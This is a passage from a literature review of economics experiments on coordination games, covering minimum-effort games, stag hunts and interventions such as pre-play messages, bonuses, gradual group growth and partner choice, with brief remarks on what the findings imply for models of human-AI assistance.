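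First choices were spread over the whole range and didn't differ detectably between the two costs, but by the fifth round they differed clearly. Over the last three rounds, average effort was 159 in the low-cost sessions (151, 166 and 159) and 126 in the high-cost sessions (131, 112 and 135). All three low-cost sessions ranked above all three high-cost ones, which would happen by chance one time in 20.

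The median rule for changing pairs extends to these costs. When a unit of effort costs a quarter of what it can bring in, raising effort increases a player's expected earnings as long as more than a quarter of the pool chooses a higher effort. Players therefore have a reason to choose efforts above the median, whereas a cost of three quarters gives them a reason to choose efforts below it. In the 1990 game the cost was exactly half, and Goeree and Holt suggest that this is why efforts in the changing pairs varied so much.

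Even when effort cost little, though, not everyone ended up choosing the highest level. In two further sessions of 20 rounds, average effort stopped moving towards either the highest or the lowest level after six or seven rounds. People who keep changing partners can apparently choose different efforts for a long time without settling on any equilibrium.

Goeree and Holt also found that three people can coordinate well if the cost of effort is low enough. The theory they were testing multiplies the number of players by the cost of effort, measured as a share of what that effort can earn. It predicts that efforts will rise if the product is below 1 and fall if it is above 1. When 12 people played in random groups of three with a cost of a tenth (a product of 0.3), efforts climbed to 170 and stayed there after the seventh round. Efforts fell among another 12 people who had a cost of a half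 (a product of 1.5).

For the pairs of 1990 the product is exactly 1, which favours neither direction, so the theory fits the results for changing pairs but doesn't predict the success of fixed ones. It is less clear how much that success depends on the cost of effort. Riedl and colleagues warn, citing other experiments, that even pairs can miss the best equilibrium if effort is costly enough or partners change. A fixed pair for whom each step of effort cost 90% of its possible benefit would face a much harder test than any of the 37 pairs in Weber's table did.

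### Fast agreement on a bad outcome

Myung and Romero (2013), in *Comparative Statics of the Minimum-Effort Coordination Game*, studied which effort levels groups settle on and how quickly. Their 60 participants at the University of California, Los Angeles each played in five successive groups of four, with membership fixed for the 15 rounds each group played. Each extra step of effort could add 1,000 points to a player's payoff and cost between 50 and 990 points. There were 15 groups at each cost. The last two columns of the table follow from the payoff formula.

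| Cost of a step | Average effort, last five rounds | Players at their group's lowest effort, first five rounds | Average points per round | Points if all choose 1 | Points if all choose 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.92 | 46% | 9,791 | 6,900 | 12,600 |
| 500 | 4.46 | 48% | 7,489 | 6,450 | 9,450 |
| 900 | 1.19 | 69% | 5,653 | 6,050 | 6,650 |
| 950 | 1.26 | 69% | 5,560 | 6,000 | 6,300 |
| 990 | 1.06 | 75% | 5,650 | 5,960 | 6,020 |

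When effort was expensive, groups settled faster and ended near effort 1. More than two thirds of players were already matching their group's lowest effort in the first five rounds, compared with fewer than half when effort was cheap. By the last five rounds, at least 86% were matching it at every cost. This share is a better measure of whether groups settled than the spread of efforts, which Myung and Romero also cite as evidence, because they measured the spread across everyone who faced the same cost. If one group settles on 7 and another on 1, the spread is large even though both groups have settled.

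Groups reached an equilibrium faster when effort was expensive, but speed alone does not show how well they did. The groups with a cost of 50 took longer and earned 9,791 points per round. If they had all chosen effort 1 from the first round, they would have reached an equilibrium at once but earned only 6,900. They still fell well short of the 12,600 available at effort 7, even though each step of effort cost only a twentieth of what it could bring in.

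The harm from settling quickly on effort 1 depends on how much more the group could have earned at higher effort. At a cost of 990, players earn only 60 points more, or about 1%, in the best equilibrium than in the worst, while a player who chooses 7 against a partner at 1 loses 5,940. A cautious group can then do little better than give up on effort 7 immediately. Groups at the three highest costs earned less than if everyone had chosen 1 throughout, because in some rounds their members chose different efforts. In the 1990 game, by contrast, a group that settled quickly on effort 1 gave up almost half of its possible earnings in every later round.

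Myung and Romero also report that average earnings rose slightly when the cost increased from 950 to 990, because groups wasted fewer rounds. The evidence is weak. Over all 15 rounds, the difference was 90 points, which could easily have arisen by chance. The difference was clearer in the opening rounds of the later groups, but the tests treat each player in each group as a separate observation, even though the four players in a group influence one another through the group's lowest effort.

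A group that settles quickly can also get stuck with the outcome of its first round. In 1991, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil published another experiment, in which payoffs depended on the group's median effort instead of its lowest. Goeree and Holt point out that the median never moved from its first-round value in any of the twelve sessions. Many of the groups, which had nine members each, stayed below the best equilibrium. Guesses made in the first round, before anyone had evidence about the others, determined what the group earned in every later round.

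### Whether more rounds help

If some groups fail because they give up too early, a longer game might give them time to recover. Berninghaus and Ehrhart (1998) seemed to confirm this with fixed groups of eight. One of six groups reached the best equilibrium in 10 rounds, three of six in 30, and five of six in 90. Devetag and Ortmann therefore listed extra rounds, with total pay held about constant, among the changes that help people coordinate.

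To keep total pay constant, Berninghaus and Ehrhart paid a ninth as much per round in the 90-round games as in the 10-round games. The smaller stakes, rather than the extra rounds, might have helped by making people more willing to experiment. Gärtner and colleagues varied the number of rounds and the stakes separately. Their groups of four played either 10 or 50 rounds, for either low pay per round or five times as much.

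Neither playing more rounds nor raising the stakes made a difference. Three of the 38 groups that played 10 rounds reached the best equilibrium, as did four of the 40 that played 50. Four of 36 groups reached it with low stakes and three of 42 with high stakes. The experiment was large enough that it would very probably have detected effects as large as those Berninghaus and Ehrhart found.

First choices were similar in the two experiments, but people adjusted differently afterwards. In the next table, "low players" chose their group's lowest effort and "high players" chose more. The ranges cover the two levels of stakes in Copenhagen.

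| Experiment | Groups at effort 7 | Low players who then raised their effort | High players who then cut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berninghaus and Ehrhart, 10 rounds | 1 of 6 | 48% | 43% |
| Berninghaus and Ehrhart, 30 rounds | 3 of 6 | 68% | 31% |
| Berninghaus and Ehrhart, 90 rounds | 5 of 6 | 62% | 21% |
| Gärtner and colleagues, 10 rounds | 3 of 38 | 18–24% | 61–62% |
| Gärtner and colleagues, 50 rounds | 4 of 40 | 8–19% | 51–71% |

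In the 1998 experiment, the players whose low effort held a group back usually raised it. In Copenhagen, such players usually kept their effort the same, and those choosing higher effort lowered theirs. The last column exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because it counts members of groups that had already reached effort 7 as high players, and they had no reason to cut their effort. The column for low players doesn't have this problem, and the gap there is just as wide.

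It is unclear why people adjusted so differently. The Copenhagen groups were half the size, which should have made coordination easier, but effort cost more relative to its benefit. Berninghaus and Ehrhart also let players revise a choice until time ran out and repeated the previous choice for anyone who did nothing. That default could explain why fewer high players lowered their effort, but it hardly explains why more low players raised theirs.

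The Copenhagen payoffs gave people good reason to use the extra rounds to try to raise their group's effort. In the low-stakes game, a round at effort 1 paid 0.60 Danish kroner and a round at effort 7 paid 0.90. Someone who jumped from 1 to 7 alone would earn nothing that round but would recover the loss in two rounds if the other three then followed. With almost 50 rounds left, even a 5% chance that they would follow made the jump worthwhile. But as in the 1990 game, players saw only the lowest effort and their own payoff, so the three people still at 1 could not see the jump. When asked afterwards how they had played, very few people said they had tried to raise their effort after the first round.

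Leng and colleagues (2018) let players change their effort almost continuously, every 0.3 seconds during a 60-second period. Over ten periods, fixed groups did no better than with ordinary rounds. Most large changes came at the start of a period, so the players in effect had about ten chances to start again.

On this evidence, extra time alone does not reliably fix coordination failure in groups. The evidence is less informative about pairs, because most fixed pairs reached effort 7 within five rounds and did not need more time. It is unclear whether the five of 37 pairs in Weber's table that failed would have recovered later.

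### From the laboratory to other partnerships

The minimum-effort game is unusually good at isolating doubt about what a partner will do. The players know the payoffs and have no conflict of interest, so someone who avoids effort 7 either doubts the partner or has made a mistake. Because the payoffs are exact, researchers can also calculate how confident a player would have to be to choose 7, and how much a group loses by settling on a lower effort.

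The exact payoff table also makes the game easier than many real partnerships, because players know from the start that a better equilibrium exists and that they can reach it by both choosing higher effort. A person with a new assistant may not know the best way of working together, or that their current habits fall short of it. The success of fixed pairs shows that two people can usually move towards a better equilibrium when both know about it, but not whether they would have discovered it themselves.

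Many people did not start at the best outcome, even though they could easily see what it was. First choices varied in every version of the game with costly effort, and players then adjusted to what the others had done. An assistance framework in which the human plays their half of the best joint policy misses this adjustment, although it correctly predicts where most fixed pairs end up. Frameworks in which the human ignores the partner's past behavior look even less realistic, because in Copenhagen most players who had chosen more than the group's lowest effort reduced their effort in the next round.

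The participants were also strangers who could not talk, and most of them played together for only 5 to 15 rounds. Devetag and Ortmann argue that people outside the laboratory usually have more to help them coordinate, so coordination failure is likely to be the exception. The laboratory results for pairs already support this. But removing the payoff table would also make the game more realistic, and would probably make it harder. Devetag and Ortmann complain that researchers have rarely matched the payoffs in these games to any real situation, so nobody knows whether a typical partnership is closer to the low or high end of Myung and Romero's range of effort costs.

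## Stag hunt experiments

A stag hunt has only two actions, so experimenters can change its payoffs more systematically than those of the minimum-effort game. Most have done so with players who change partners every round. Cooper and colleagues used their 1,000/800 game, in which stag is the better choice only if the partner is more than 80% likely to play it. Each player met every other member of the group twice. When players couldn't send messages beforehand, they overwhelmingly chose hare. The experiment helped persuade many economists that people settle on the risk-dominant action.

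Dal Bó and colleagues combined these results with those of two later experiments whose payoffs were equivalent. Of the 80 players, 41% chose stag in round 1 and 13% in round 8. In round 1, stag would have earned an average of about 410 points against this pool, while hare earned a sure 800. Players who switched to hare were responding correctly to the pool, but they made the good outcome less likely for everyone.

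*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) found the same shift away from stag in two further games with different payoffs. About half of the players chose stag at first, and none did by round 8.

### Equal basins, unequal incentives

Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, asked whether the direction of learning depends only on stag's basin of attraction, the highest probability of the partner playing hare at which stag is still the better reply. They compared three games in which this probability was 0.2. Eight groups of eight people played each game for 75 rounds, with partners redrawn within the group.

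| | Strong incentive | Medium incentive | Weak incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play stag | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Stag against hare | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hare against stag | 35 | 40 | 42 |
| Both play hare | 40 | 20 | 12 |
| Hare's average advantage if half the others play stag | 15 | 7.5 | 4.5 |

If the partner plays stag with probability p, the average payoff of stag minus that of hare is 50(p − 0.8) in the strong-incentive game, 25(p − 0.8) in the medium one and 15(p − 0.8) in the weak one. In all three games, stag is therefore the better reply when p is above 0.8 and hare when it is below, but choosing the worse reply lowers the average payoff by over three times as much in the strong-incentive game as in the weak one.

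Stronger incentives made play settle faster, but on less efficient outcomes. Between rounds 1 and 8, stag fell from 53% to 31% of choices in the strong-incentive game and from 70% to 55% in the medium-incentive game. In the last round, 5% of players chose stag in the strong-incentive game and 44% in the weak-incentive game.

One explanation is that each game started with too few stag players, so hare was usually the better reply, and people noticed this sooner when choosing stag lost them more. Slower learning gives a group more time to drift over the 80% mark by chance. *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) describes a similar effect in a simulation, where two artificial learners that didn't know the payoffs reached the stag equilibrium when they learned slowly and were prone to mistakes.

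But players also had more to gain from stag in the weak-incentive game. A group that settled on hare in that game earned 12 per round instead of 45, a loss of 73%. In the strong-incentive game, it earned 40 instead of 45, a loss of 11%. The larger gain may have kept players in the weak-incentive game trying stag, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of slower learning.

Other evidence suggests that the size of the gain from reaching the better equilibrium matters. *Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024) discusses two games with the same basin of attraction, about 0.46, and the same incentive to choose the best reply. In one game, the stag equilibrium paid 62 and the hare equilibrium 61, while the other had a larger gap. Over 75 rounds, stag fell from 64% to 50% of choices in the game with the small gap and rose from 81% to 88% in the other. The effect's size is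 uncertain, since one set of tests in the original analysis found a difference in only 34 of the 75 rounds, even at a lenient threshold. But Silva also found that the gap between the equilibria helped predict choices in data from ten experiments with 33 games.

Schmidt, Shupp and colleagues (2003), in *Playing safe in coordination games*, had reached the opposite conclusion. They used two games with a basin of 0.5 and two with a basin of 0.25, and found that risk dominance affected choices but the advantage of the efficient equilibrium did not. With only four games, they could easily have missed an effect seen across 33 games.

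### How much the basin explains

Dal Bó and colleagues pooled eight experiments with 970 players. Players chose stag more often when its basin of attraction was larger, and this link grew stronger with experience, but basin size left much of the variation in choices unexplained. Among games with basins between 0.1 and 0.5, the share of players choosing stag in round 8 ranged from 0% to 90%. Results also varied between groups playing the same game. In the medium-incentive game of Battalio and colleagues, only one player in one group of eight chose stag in round 8, while seven did in another group.

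These data exclude fixed pairs, but at a basin of 0.2, stag was more common in experiments where the same two people could expect to meet more often. In the games of Battalio and colleagues, two members of a group met about 11 times on average over 75 rounds, whereas players with the 1,000/800 payoffs met once or twice. By round 8, a typical pair in a group of eight had met only about once, so if repeated meetings explain the difference, they must have done so mainly by affecting what players expected. The payoffs and the number of rounds also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

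The same researchers then ran an experiment of their own with a much wider range of payoffs. In each of 15 rounds, players at Brown University saw 16 stag hunts on one screen and chose an action in each. They never met the same partner twice. In every game, players earned 90 each if both chose stag and 60 each if both chose hare. The table below shows the percentage of the 70 players who chose stag in the last round, with the basin in parentheses.

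| Hare against stag pays | Stag against hare pays 40 | Pays 30 | Pays 20 | Pays 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 50% (0.20) | 21% (0.14) | 11% (0.11) | 9% (0.09) |
| 65 | 84% (0.56) | 36% (0.45) | 20% (0.38) | 10% (0.33) |
| 45 | 96% (0.69) | 80% (0.60) | 40% (0.53) | 19% (0.47) |
| 25 | 97% (0.76) | 96% (0.68) | 91% (0.62) | 57% (0.57) |

Stag generally became more common as the basin grew, but there were exceptions. Half of the players chose it in a game with a basin of 0.20, compared with 40% in a game with a basin of 0.53, where stag is the risk-dominant action. A player who hunts stag alone gets 40 instead of 60 in the first game, and only 20 in the second. People seem to give more weight to the payoff from hunting stag alone than the size of the basin implies.

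The basin is more useful when combined with the share of people choosing stag in the first round. Stag is the better reply when the share of others choosing it is above a tipping point of 1 minus the basin, so a pool that starts above this point should move towards stag, and one that starts below it should move towards hare. Dal Bó and colleagues report results for 14 combinations of payoffs in the older data and for the 16 games above. The share choosing stag moved in the predicted direction in 25 of these 30 cases and stayed level in one. In the other four it fell, even though the pools had started 1 to 19 percentage points above the tipping point.

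All four failures were in the same direction, which suggests that play converges on stag only when the game favors stag by some margin. Silva likewise found that stag needed a larger advantage than hare did for play to converge on it. Small differences between groups could also explain part of the pattern, because a pool can be above the tipping point on average while some of its groups are below it. In the game with a basin of 0.57, stag rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another.

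Playing 16 games at once also made people more cautious. In separate sessions, 134 people played just one of the games each, and they chose stag significantly more often. In the game with a basin of 0.38, stag had fallen to 20% among people playing all 16 games, but among those playing only that game it became more common with experience and reached high levels. Dal Bó and colleagues suspected that 16 games were too much to think about, and tested this by adding three more actions to the single games. People chose stag about as often in these more complicated games, so this kind of complexity does not seem to be the reason.

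### With the same partner throughout

*Repetition and Signalling* (Clark and Sefton, 2001) compared fixed pairs with players who changed partners. In the first round, 60% of players with a fixed partner and 30% of the others chose stag.

Learning cannot explain this difference, because nobody had yet seen anyone else's choice. The two groups differed only in whether they expected to keep the same partner. Someone with a fixed partner can use the first round to signal a willingness to hunt stag, which makes little sense if the partner is about to change.

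An early attempt is also a cheap way to find out whether a partner is willing. Suppose a pair will play the 1,000/800 game for n rounds. One player tries stag in round 1 and continues if the partner also chose it, in which case both hunt stag to the end. Otherwise the player hunts hare from then on. If p is the probability that the partner starts with stag, trying it beats hunting hare throughout when

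1,000n × p + 800(n − 1) × (1 − p) > 800n

which simplifies to p > 4 / (n + 4). For a single round, p has to be above 0.8. For ten rounds it only has to be above about 0.29, and for twenty about 0.17. This calculation assumes that a failed attempt never persuades the partner, so if signals sometimes work, the hurdle is lower still. Clark and Sefton's first-round result shows that people thought ahead, but it can't show how much they wanted to influence the partner and how much they wanted to find out what the partner was like.

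The share of people who start with stag has a large effect on how pairs begin. If partners choose independently and 60% of people start with stag, both partners do so in 36% of pairs. If only 30% of people start with stag, both partners do so in 9% of pairs. The first group therefore has four times the share of pairs with a good precedent after one round.

### How pairs get stuck

Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel (2011), in *Patience and coordination in the repeated stag hunt*, had fixed pairs play ten rounds at George Mason University and analysed the choices of 167 people. The safe action, which they called rabbit, was risk-dominant. After each round, players learned only their own earnings. Because rabbit paid the same whatever the partner did, a player who chose it could not tell whether the partner had tried stag.

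Both good and bad outcomes tended to last. Of the pairs that hunted stag together in one round, 93% did so again in the next, while 88% of the pairs that didn't failed again. If every failing pair had the same 12% chance of success in each round, about half would still be failing after five more rounds. But some pairs were surely more likely to succeed than others, so those that had failed for longest probably had less than a 12% chance.

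A player who hunted stag alone tried it again in the next round only 51% of the time. The attempt couldn't signal anything to the partner, who didn't see it. Both players had to choose stag in the same round to succeed, so a player who gave up quickly was likely to miss the round when the partner tried. The 2026 guarantees for assistance games depend on a human who sticks to a plan while the assistant learns to respond. About half of these players gave up on stag after one failed attempt, but they had no reason to think that their partner was learning from it.

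These figures don't prove that a bad round causes the next one. Cautious people hunt hare both early and late, so pairs with a bad history would do worse even if history had no effect. Al-Ubaydli, in *How Large Looms the Ghost of the Past?*, therefore randomized the histories that players experienced. Precedent still mattered, but less than it appeared to when pairs produced their own histories, because some of the apparent effect came from differences in players' attitudes to risk. Schmidt and colleagues, whose experiment included fixed pairs, also found that history influenced play, both within a series of rounds and from one series to the next.

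Keeping the same partner can even do harm if the two people also have a conflict elsewhere. In *Interplay of Cooperation and Coordination in Indefinitely Repeated Games*, Laferrière, Montez and colleagues had people play two games in every round: a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by letting the other down. Some people had the same partner in both games and others had a different partner in each. People with the same partner in both occasionally punished betrayal in one game by refusing to cooperate in the other. This undermined both games and made poor outcomes more frequent, although in theory the ability to punish across games should help.

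### Which people reach the stag equilibrium

Al-Ubaydli and colleagues also measured their players' intelligence, patience and attitudes to risk. The intelligence test consisted of 60 visual patterns, each with a missing piece. To measure patience, they asked players to choose between $10 the next day and a larger amount a week later, and varied the larger amount.

Only patience predicted whether pairs succeeded. If both players were one standard deviation more patient, the pair was 15 percentage points more likely to hunt stag together in a given round and earned $1.20 more in total. Success depended on the patience of the less patient partner. Patient players chose stag only slightly more often than impatient ones (66% versus 62% of the time), but they switched between the two actions less, which made them easier to coordinate with.

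Patience about money is an odd explanation for this, because all ten rounds took place in one sitting and players were paid for the game only after the session ended. A player who preferred money today to money next week had no reason to favor early rounds over late ones. The test may instead have identified people who generally make steadier choices. That would fit the finding about switching, and it would mean that steadiness is the trait to look for in a partner.

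Intelligence had no effect among these pairs, whereas Gärtner and colleagues found that groups of four reached higher effort when their members scored better on the cognitive reflection test. The two tests measure different things, and coordinating in a group of four may require more reasoning about others than coordinating in a pair. In the stag hunt experiment, pairs of men were 40 percentage points more likely than pairs of women to hunt stag together. Measured attitudes to risk did not account for this difference, which remains unexplained.

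Evidence on whether risk aversion discourages people from choosing stag is mixed. Al-Ubaydli found that risk-averse people chose stag less often in a three-round game, but that analysis did not control for other traits. Dal Bó and colleagues tested this more directly by changing how they paid people. In some sessions, each point added a percentage point to the chance of winning $35 instead of converting into a fixed amount. With only one prize to win, even a risk-averse person should want as many points as possible. If risk aversion had been discouraging stag, people should have chosen it more often in these sessions, but by the last round the difference was not significant in any of the 16 games.

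In *Coordination and Cooperation*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025) compared people's choices in a stag hunt with their behavior in indefinitely repeated games, which have no known last round and in which cooperation can pay if both players keep it up. People who chose stag were significantly more likely to cooperate in the repeated games. Earlier researchers had little success finding personal characteristics associated with cooperation in such games. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that some people are less deterred by strategic uncertainty (not knowing what others will do) and are therefore more willing to start a cooperative relationship.

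If that is right, a pair's success depends partly on who is in it, and no single model of a learner will describe everyone. But a correlation between two laboratory games doesn't show how far the trait extends, and stag players may share other traits that also make them cooperative.

### When the payoffs keep changing

Unlike all of these experiments, which repeated the same payoffs, Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio (2000), in *Strategic Similarity and Emergent Conventions*, changed the payoffs every round. Hare paid a sure amount that varied between what a lone stag player got and what each player got when both hunted stag. The sure amount's position in this range, from 0 to 1, is q. Stag was the better choice if the partner was more than q likely to play it, and hare was risk-dominant whenever q was above 0.5. The action labels also changed, so players had to work out afresh which action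 was which.

Efficient play reached about 90%, even in rounds where hare was risk-dominant. That rate was far higher than in most groups with constant payoffs and changing partners.

Payoffs that change between rounds may help because they weaken bad precedents. If two players fail to coordinate in one round, the next round is a slightly different problem, to which the earlier failure doesn't clearly apply. Players need a rule that works across all the games, and "choose the action that is best if we both choose it" is about the simplest one. Rounds with a low q also let people practise the rule when it carries little risk.

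The experiment with 16 games shows that variety alone is not enough, since people chose stag less often there than when they played a single game. But those 16 games stayed the same in every round, so players could build up a separate history for each and give up on the risky ones. In a later experiment, payoffs again varied from round to round, and play again approached the efficient outcome, whether players knew the exact payoffs or only a noisy estimate of them. Its designers cautioned that this may be due more to peculiarities of the setup than to a general preference for the efficient equilibrium. Still, most people who work together face a series of similar tasks, not the same task 75 times, so the experiments with constant payoffs may make coordination look harder than it is.

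### Where stag hunts and minimum-effort games agree

A two-player minimum-effort game with only two effort levels is a stag hunt. If players in the 1990 game could choose only 1 or 7, effort 7 would have a basin of 0.5. Dal Bó and colleagues have data on 90 people who played stag hunts with this structure and changed partners every round. The share choosing stag rose from 69% in round 1 to 90% in round 8. Players who changed partners in the 1990 game, which had seven effort levels, showed no clear trend.

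Players' best replies to the pool explain both results. When 69% of the pool chooses stag and the tipping point is 50%, stag is the better reply for everyone. With seven effort levels, the best reply was the pool's median effort, so players had no reason to shift the median. Payoffs also have a similar effect in both games. Goeree and Holt's pairs chose lower efforts when effort cost more, just as people choose stag less often when its basin of attraction is smaller.

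In both kinds of game, the groups that agreed fastest often settled on the worse equilibrium. Myung and Romero's groups settled fastest when effort was most expensive, and Battalio and colleagues' groups settled fastest when the incentive to choose the best reply was strongest. In both experiments, the groups that gave up on the better equilibrium fastest also had little to lose by doing so.

The advantage of a fixed partner appears in both games, but it looks larger in the minimum-effort game. In 86% of the pairs that Weber compiled, the lowest effort was 7 by the fifth round. In the stag hunt run by Al-Ubaydli and colleagues, players chose stag only about 64% of the time over ten rounds, so on average no more than about 64% of pairs hunted stag together. The payoffs in that stag hunt favoured the safe action, while those in the 1990 minimum-effort game were evenly balanced, and this may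 be enough to explain the gap. Players who could raise effort one step at a time could also test a partner's willingness at less risk than players who had to choose between stag and hare.

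## What helps people leave a bad equilibrium

In the median-effort game, groups never moved away from their first-round median, and the payoffs show why. When van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991), in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, ran this game, each of nine players chose a number from 1 to 7. In the main version, players earned more when the group's median was high and lost money for being far from it:

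payoff = $0.10 × median − $0.05 × (own number − median)² + $0.60

Each player earns $1.30 if all nine choose 7, and $1.00 if all nine choose 4. If the group is at 4 and one player switches to 7, the median stays at 4 and that player earns $0.55. Raising the median takes five players, and each of them has to expect the other four to switch in the same round.

A bad equilibrium is harder to leave in the minimum-effort game, because everyone has to raise their effort. In *Measuring “Group Cohesion” to Reveal the Power of Social Relationships*, Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2022) had eight groups of four strangers play a version with expensive effort for 50 rounds. Six groups were stuck at the lowest effort by round 4, and the other two by rounds 10 and 22.

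Interventions can help show whether players stay in a bad equilibrium because of a bad history or their own caution, as Al-Ubaydli's randomized histories can. If the same people do much better after a small change in the game, caution alone can't have kept them there.

### Messages before play

Cooper and colleagues let players announce their intended action before each round of the 1,000/800 stag hunt. Messages were free, and senders didn't have to keep their word. Without messages, partners almost never hunted stag together in the later rounds. Both partners hunted stag in 53% of pairs when one could send a message and in 91% when both could.

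Messages don't change the payoffs, so they must work by changing beliefs. A player who announces stag still has to be more than 80% sure, before playing it, that the partner will believe the message and play stag too. The sender of a one-way message gets no reply, but when both players send messages, each learns that the other is also thinking of stag.

The payoffs also made the announcements fairly credible. A player who chose hare earned 800 whatever the partner did, so someone planning to hunt hare had nothing to gain from tricking the partner into hunting stag. In many other stag hunts, a hare player earns more against a stag player than against another hare player, so they have a reason to announce stag falsely, and their partner should trust the message less.

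Players in these experiments changed partners and could send messages before every round, so the results don't show whether a pair would keep hunting stag after losing the ability to talk. A fixed pair probably would, since a few successful rounds would give each partner better evidence of what the other will do than any message.

Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, had whole groups announce their choices in median- and minimum-effort games and found that the announcements helped. But Riedl and colleagues describe the results for groups of moderate size as mixed, and Weber notes that large groups find coordination difficult even when they can communicate. A player in a minimum-effort group of 15 has to believe 14 announcements, rather than the single announcement a player in a pair has to believe.

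### A temporary bonus

Brandts and Cooper (2006), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, started with groups that had already failed to coordinate. Four "employees" of a firm repeatedly chose among five effort levels, and each received a bonus that depended on the group's lowest effort. Unlike the players in the 1990 minimum-effort game, they could see everyone's effort after each round.

The initial bonus was low. Each step of effort cost a player 50 points and earned 60 if the other three players took it too, so a step was worthwhile only for someone more than 83% sure that all three would. Most firms ended up at the lowest effort. The experimenters then raised the bonus by different amounts for different firms. At the highest bonus, a step earned 140 points if everyone took it, so a player needed to be only 36% sure that the others would.

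Raising the bonus improved coordination, but large increases worked no better than small ones. When the experimenters later reduced the bonus, firms that had reached higher effort mostly stayed there. Restarting the game without changing the bonus did not help firms recover. Raising the bonus was less effective for firms that had failed to coordinate for longer, though it still helped.

If the size of the bonus increase doesn't matter, the extra money can't be the main reason people tried harder. Brandts and Cooper think the increase served as a signal. After a few rounds, most employees probably understood that high effort would be better for everyone, but they had no reason to expect the others to try it at the same time. A raise that everyone hears about gives them one. Nearly all employees increased their effort when the bonus rose, whatever the size of the increase. Those who held back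 at first often followed once they saw colleagues working harder, which they couldn't have done if they had seen only the group minimum.

Gächter and colleagues found that the size of the bonus did matter when they set it at the start and left it there. They gave separate sets of 60 strangers a bonus rate of 6, 14, 22 or 30. The rates of 6 and 14 were the lowest and highest in Brandts and Cooper's experiment. Average minimum effort was higher at each higher rate, and at the lowest rate it was close to the worst possible level. The two results are compatible if a bonus always makes high effort less risky, and a change in the bonus partway through also gives everyone a cue to raise their effort at the same time. Groups that have the same bonus from the start would get only the first benefit.

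The gain doesn't always last after a subsidy ends. In another experiment with temporary subsidies, coordination stayed high in most groups whose payoffs depended partly on chance, but declined in groups whose payoffs were certain. One possible reason is that players who coordinate for a subsidy stop looking for other reasons to coordinate.

### Growing from a successful pair

Since pairs usually succeed and large groups usually fail, Weber tried building a large group out of a pair. Twelve students attended each session, but only two played at first. The others joined later, almost always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew. In nine sessions newcomers saw the lowest effort chosen in each earlier round, and in three they didn't. Each payoff was 40 cents lower than in the 1990 game.

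The pairs again did well, with 11 of the 12 reaching effort 7 for at least two consecutive rounds before anyone joined, and the other reaching 6. The table shows the lowest effort in each group in its fourth round with 12 players.

| How the group began | Lowest effort in each session |
|---|---|
| All 12 from the start | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |
| As a pair, newcomers saw the history | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 |
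| As a pair, newcomers did not see it | 1, 1, 1 |

Three of the nine groups with a shared history stayed at effort 7 as they grew from two players to 12. No group that began with 12 players reached that level in any round. When each session is treated as one observation, the advantage over groups that started large is only weakly significant (p = 0.1), but the efficient groups of 12 are still notable because earlier experiments had never produced any.

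Growth changed members' beliefs but not the payoffs. A newcomer who has seen a run of 7s expects another 7, and the existing members know that the newcomer has seen it. Without that shared knowledge, the minimum fell below 7 by the time a group had four members and reached 1 by eight. In each of these sessions, at least six of the ten newcomers chose less than 7 in their first round, so the failure wasn't due to one unusually cautious person.

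People can also learn the wrong lesson from their group's history. In one session, the minimum effort fell by one as the group grew, and several members came to expect the drop and lowered their effort in advance. In a related experiment, Weber let one participant in each group, the manager, decide how fast to add people. All four managers added people too quickly at first. Two started again, added people more slowly, and reached 12 players with minimum efforts of 6 and 7.

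This method protects a good equilibrium from new arrivals. As Weber points out, it offers nothing to a large group that is already stuck.

### Choosing one's partners

Riedl and colleagues let players of the minimum-effort game avoid bad partners. In each of 30 rounds, group members chose an effort level and whom to interact with. Two people were connected only if both agreed. A player's payoff depended on the lowest effort among the player and their connections, and was multiplied by the share of the other group members they were connected to.

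Suppose seven members of a group of eight choose effort 7 and one chooses 1. If everyone stays connected, the seven earn 10 points each and the low player earns 70. If the seven cut that person off, each of them earns 6/7 of 130, or about 111, and the excluded player gets nothing, so low effort is no longer the safe choice.

| | Groups of 8, fixed | Groups of 8, free choice | Groups of 24, fixed | Groups of 24, free choice |
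|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effort | 4.00 | 6.85 | 1.78 | 6.83 |
| Group's points per round | 629.5 | 913.1 | 1,492.6 | 2,443.6 |
| Most points possible | 1,040 | 1,040 | 3,120 | 3,120 |

Groups with free choice of partners earned 45% more than those without it when they had eight members, and 64% more when they had 24. First-round efforts in the groups of eight were similar with and without free choice, so the difference came from how people responded to one another. In these groups, a player whose effort was the lowest among a partner's connections had a 38.5% chance of losing that partner in the next round, compared with 0.6% for someone who had worked at least as hard as the partner. Between 72% and 81% of low-effort players raised their effort after being cut off. Cutting someone off reduced the player's own short-term earnings slightly more than half of the time, much like paying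 to punish.

People mostly excluded others in the early rounds. In groups of 24, the share of possible connections that people made fell from 88% in round 1 to 59% in round 3, then rose to at least 97% by round 11 and stayed there. By then, people were playing much the same game as the fixed groups, but choosing effort 7.

Letting people choose their partners changes incentives directly, because players who make little effort lose partners. It also makes high effort safer, since a player can drop a low-effort partner and keep playing. The experiment never removed this choice, so it is unclear whether people would keep making high effort without it. Riedl and colleagues think the threat of exclusion still matters in groups where nobody is being excluded.

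### Playing with friends

All of these interventions change the game. Gächter and colleagues kept the game the same and varied how close the players were. They invited groups of four friends and either kept them together or split them up among groups of people who didn't know one another well. Players chose efforts from 1 to 5 over eight rounds, with the low bonus from Brandts and Cooper's game.

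Each player rated how close they felt to every other member of their group on two scales. For one, they chose among seven pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. For the other, they rated to what extent the word "we" described the relationship. A group's cohesion, from 1 to 7, was the average of the ratings each member gave to the person they felt least close to.

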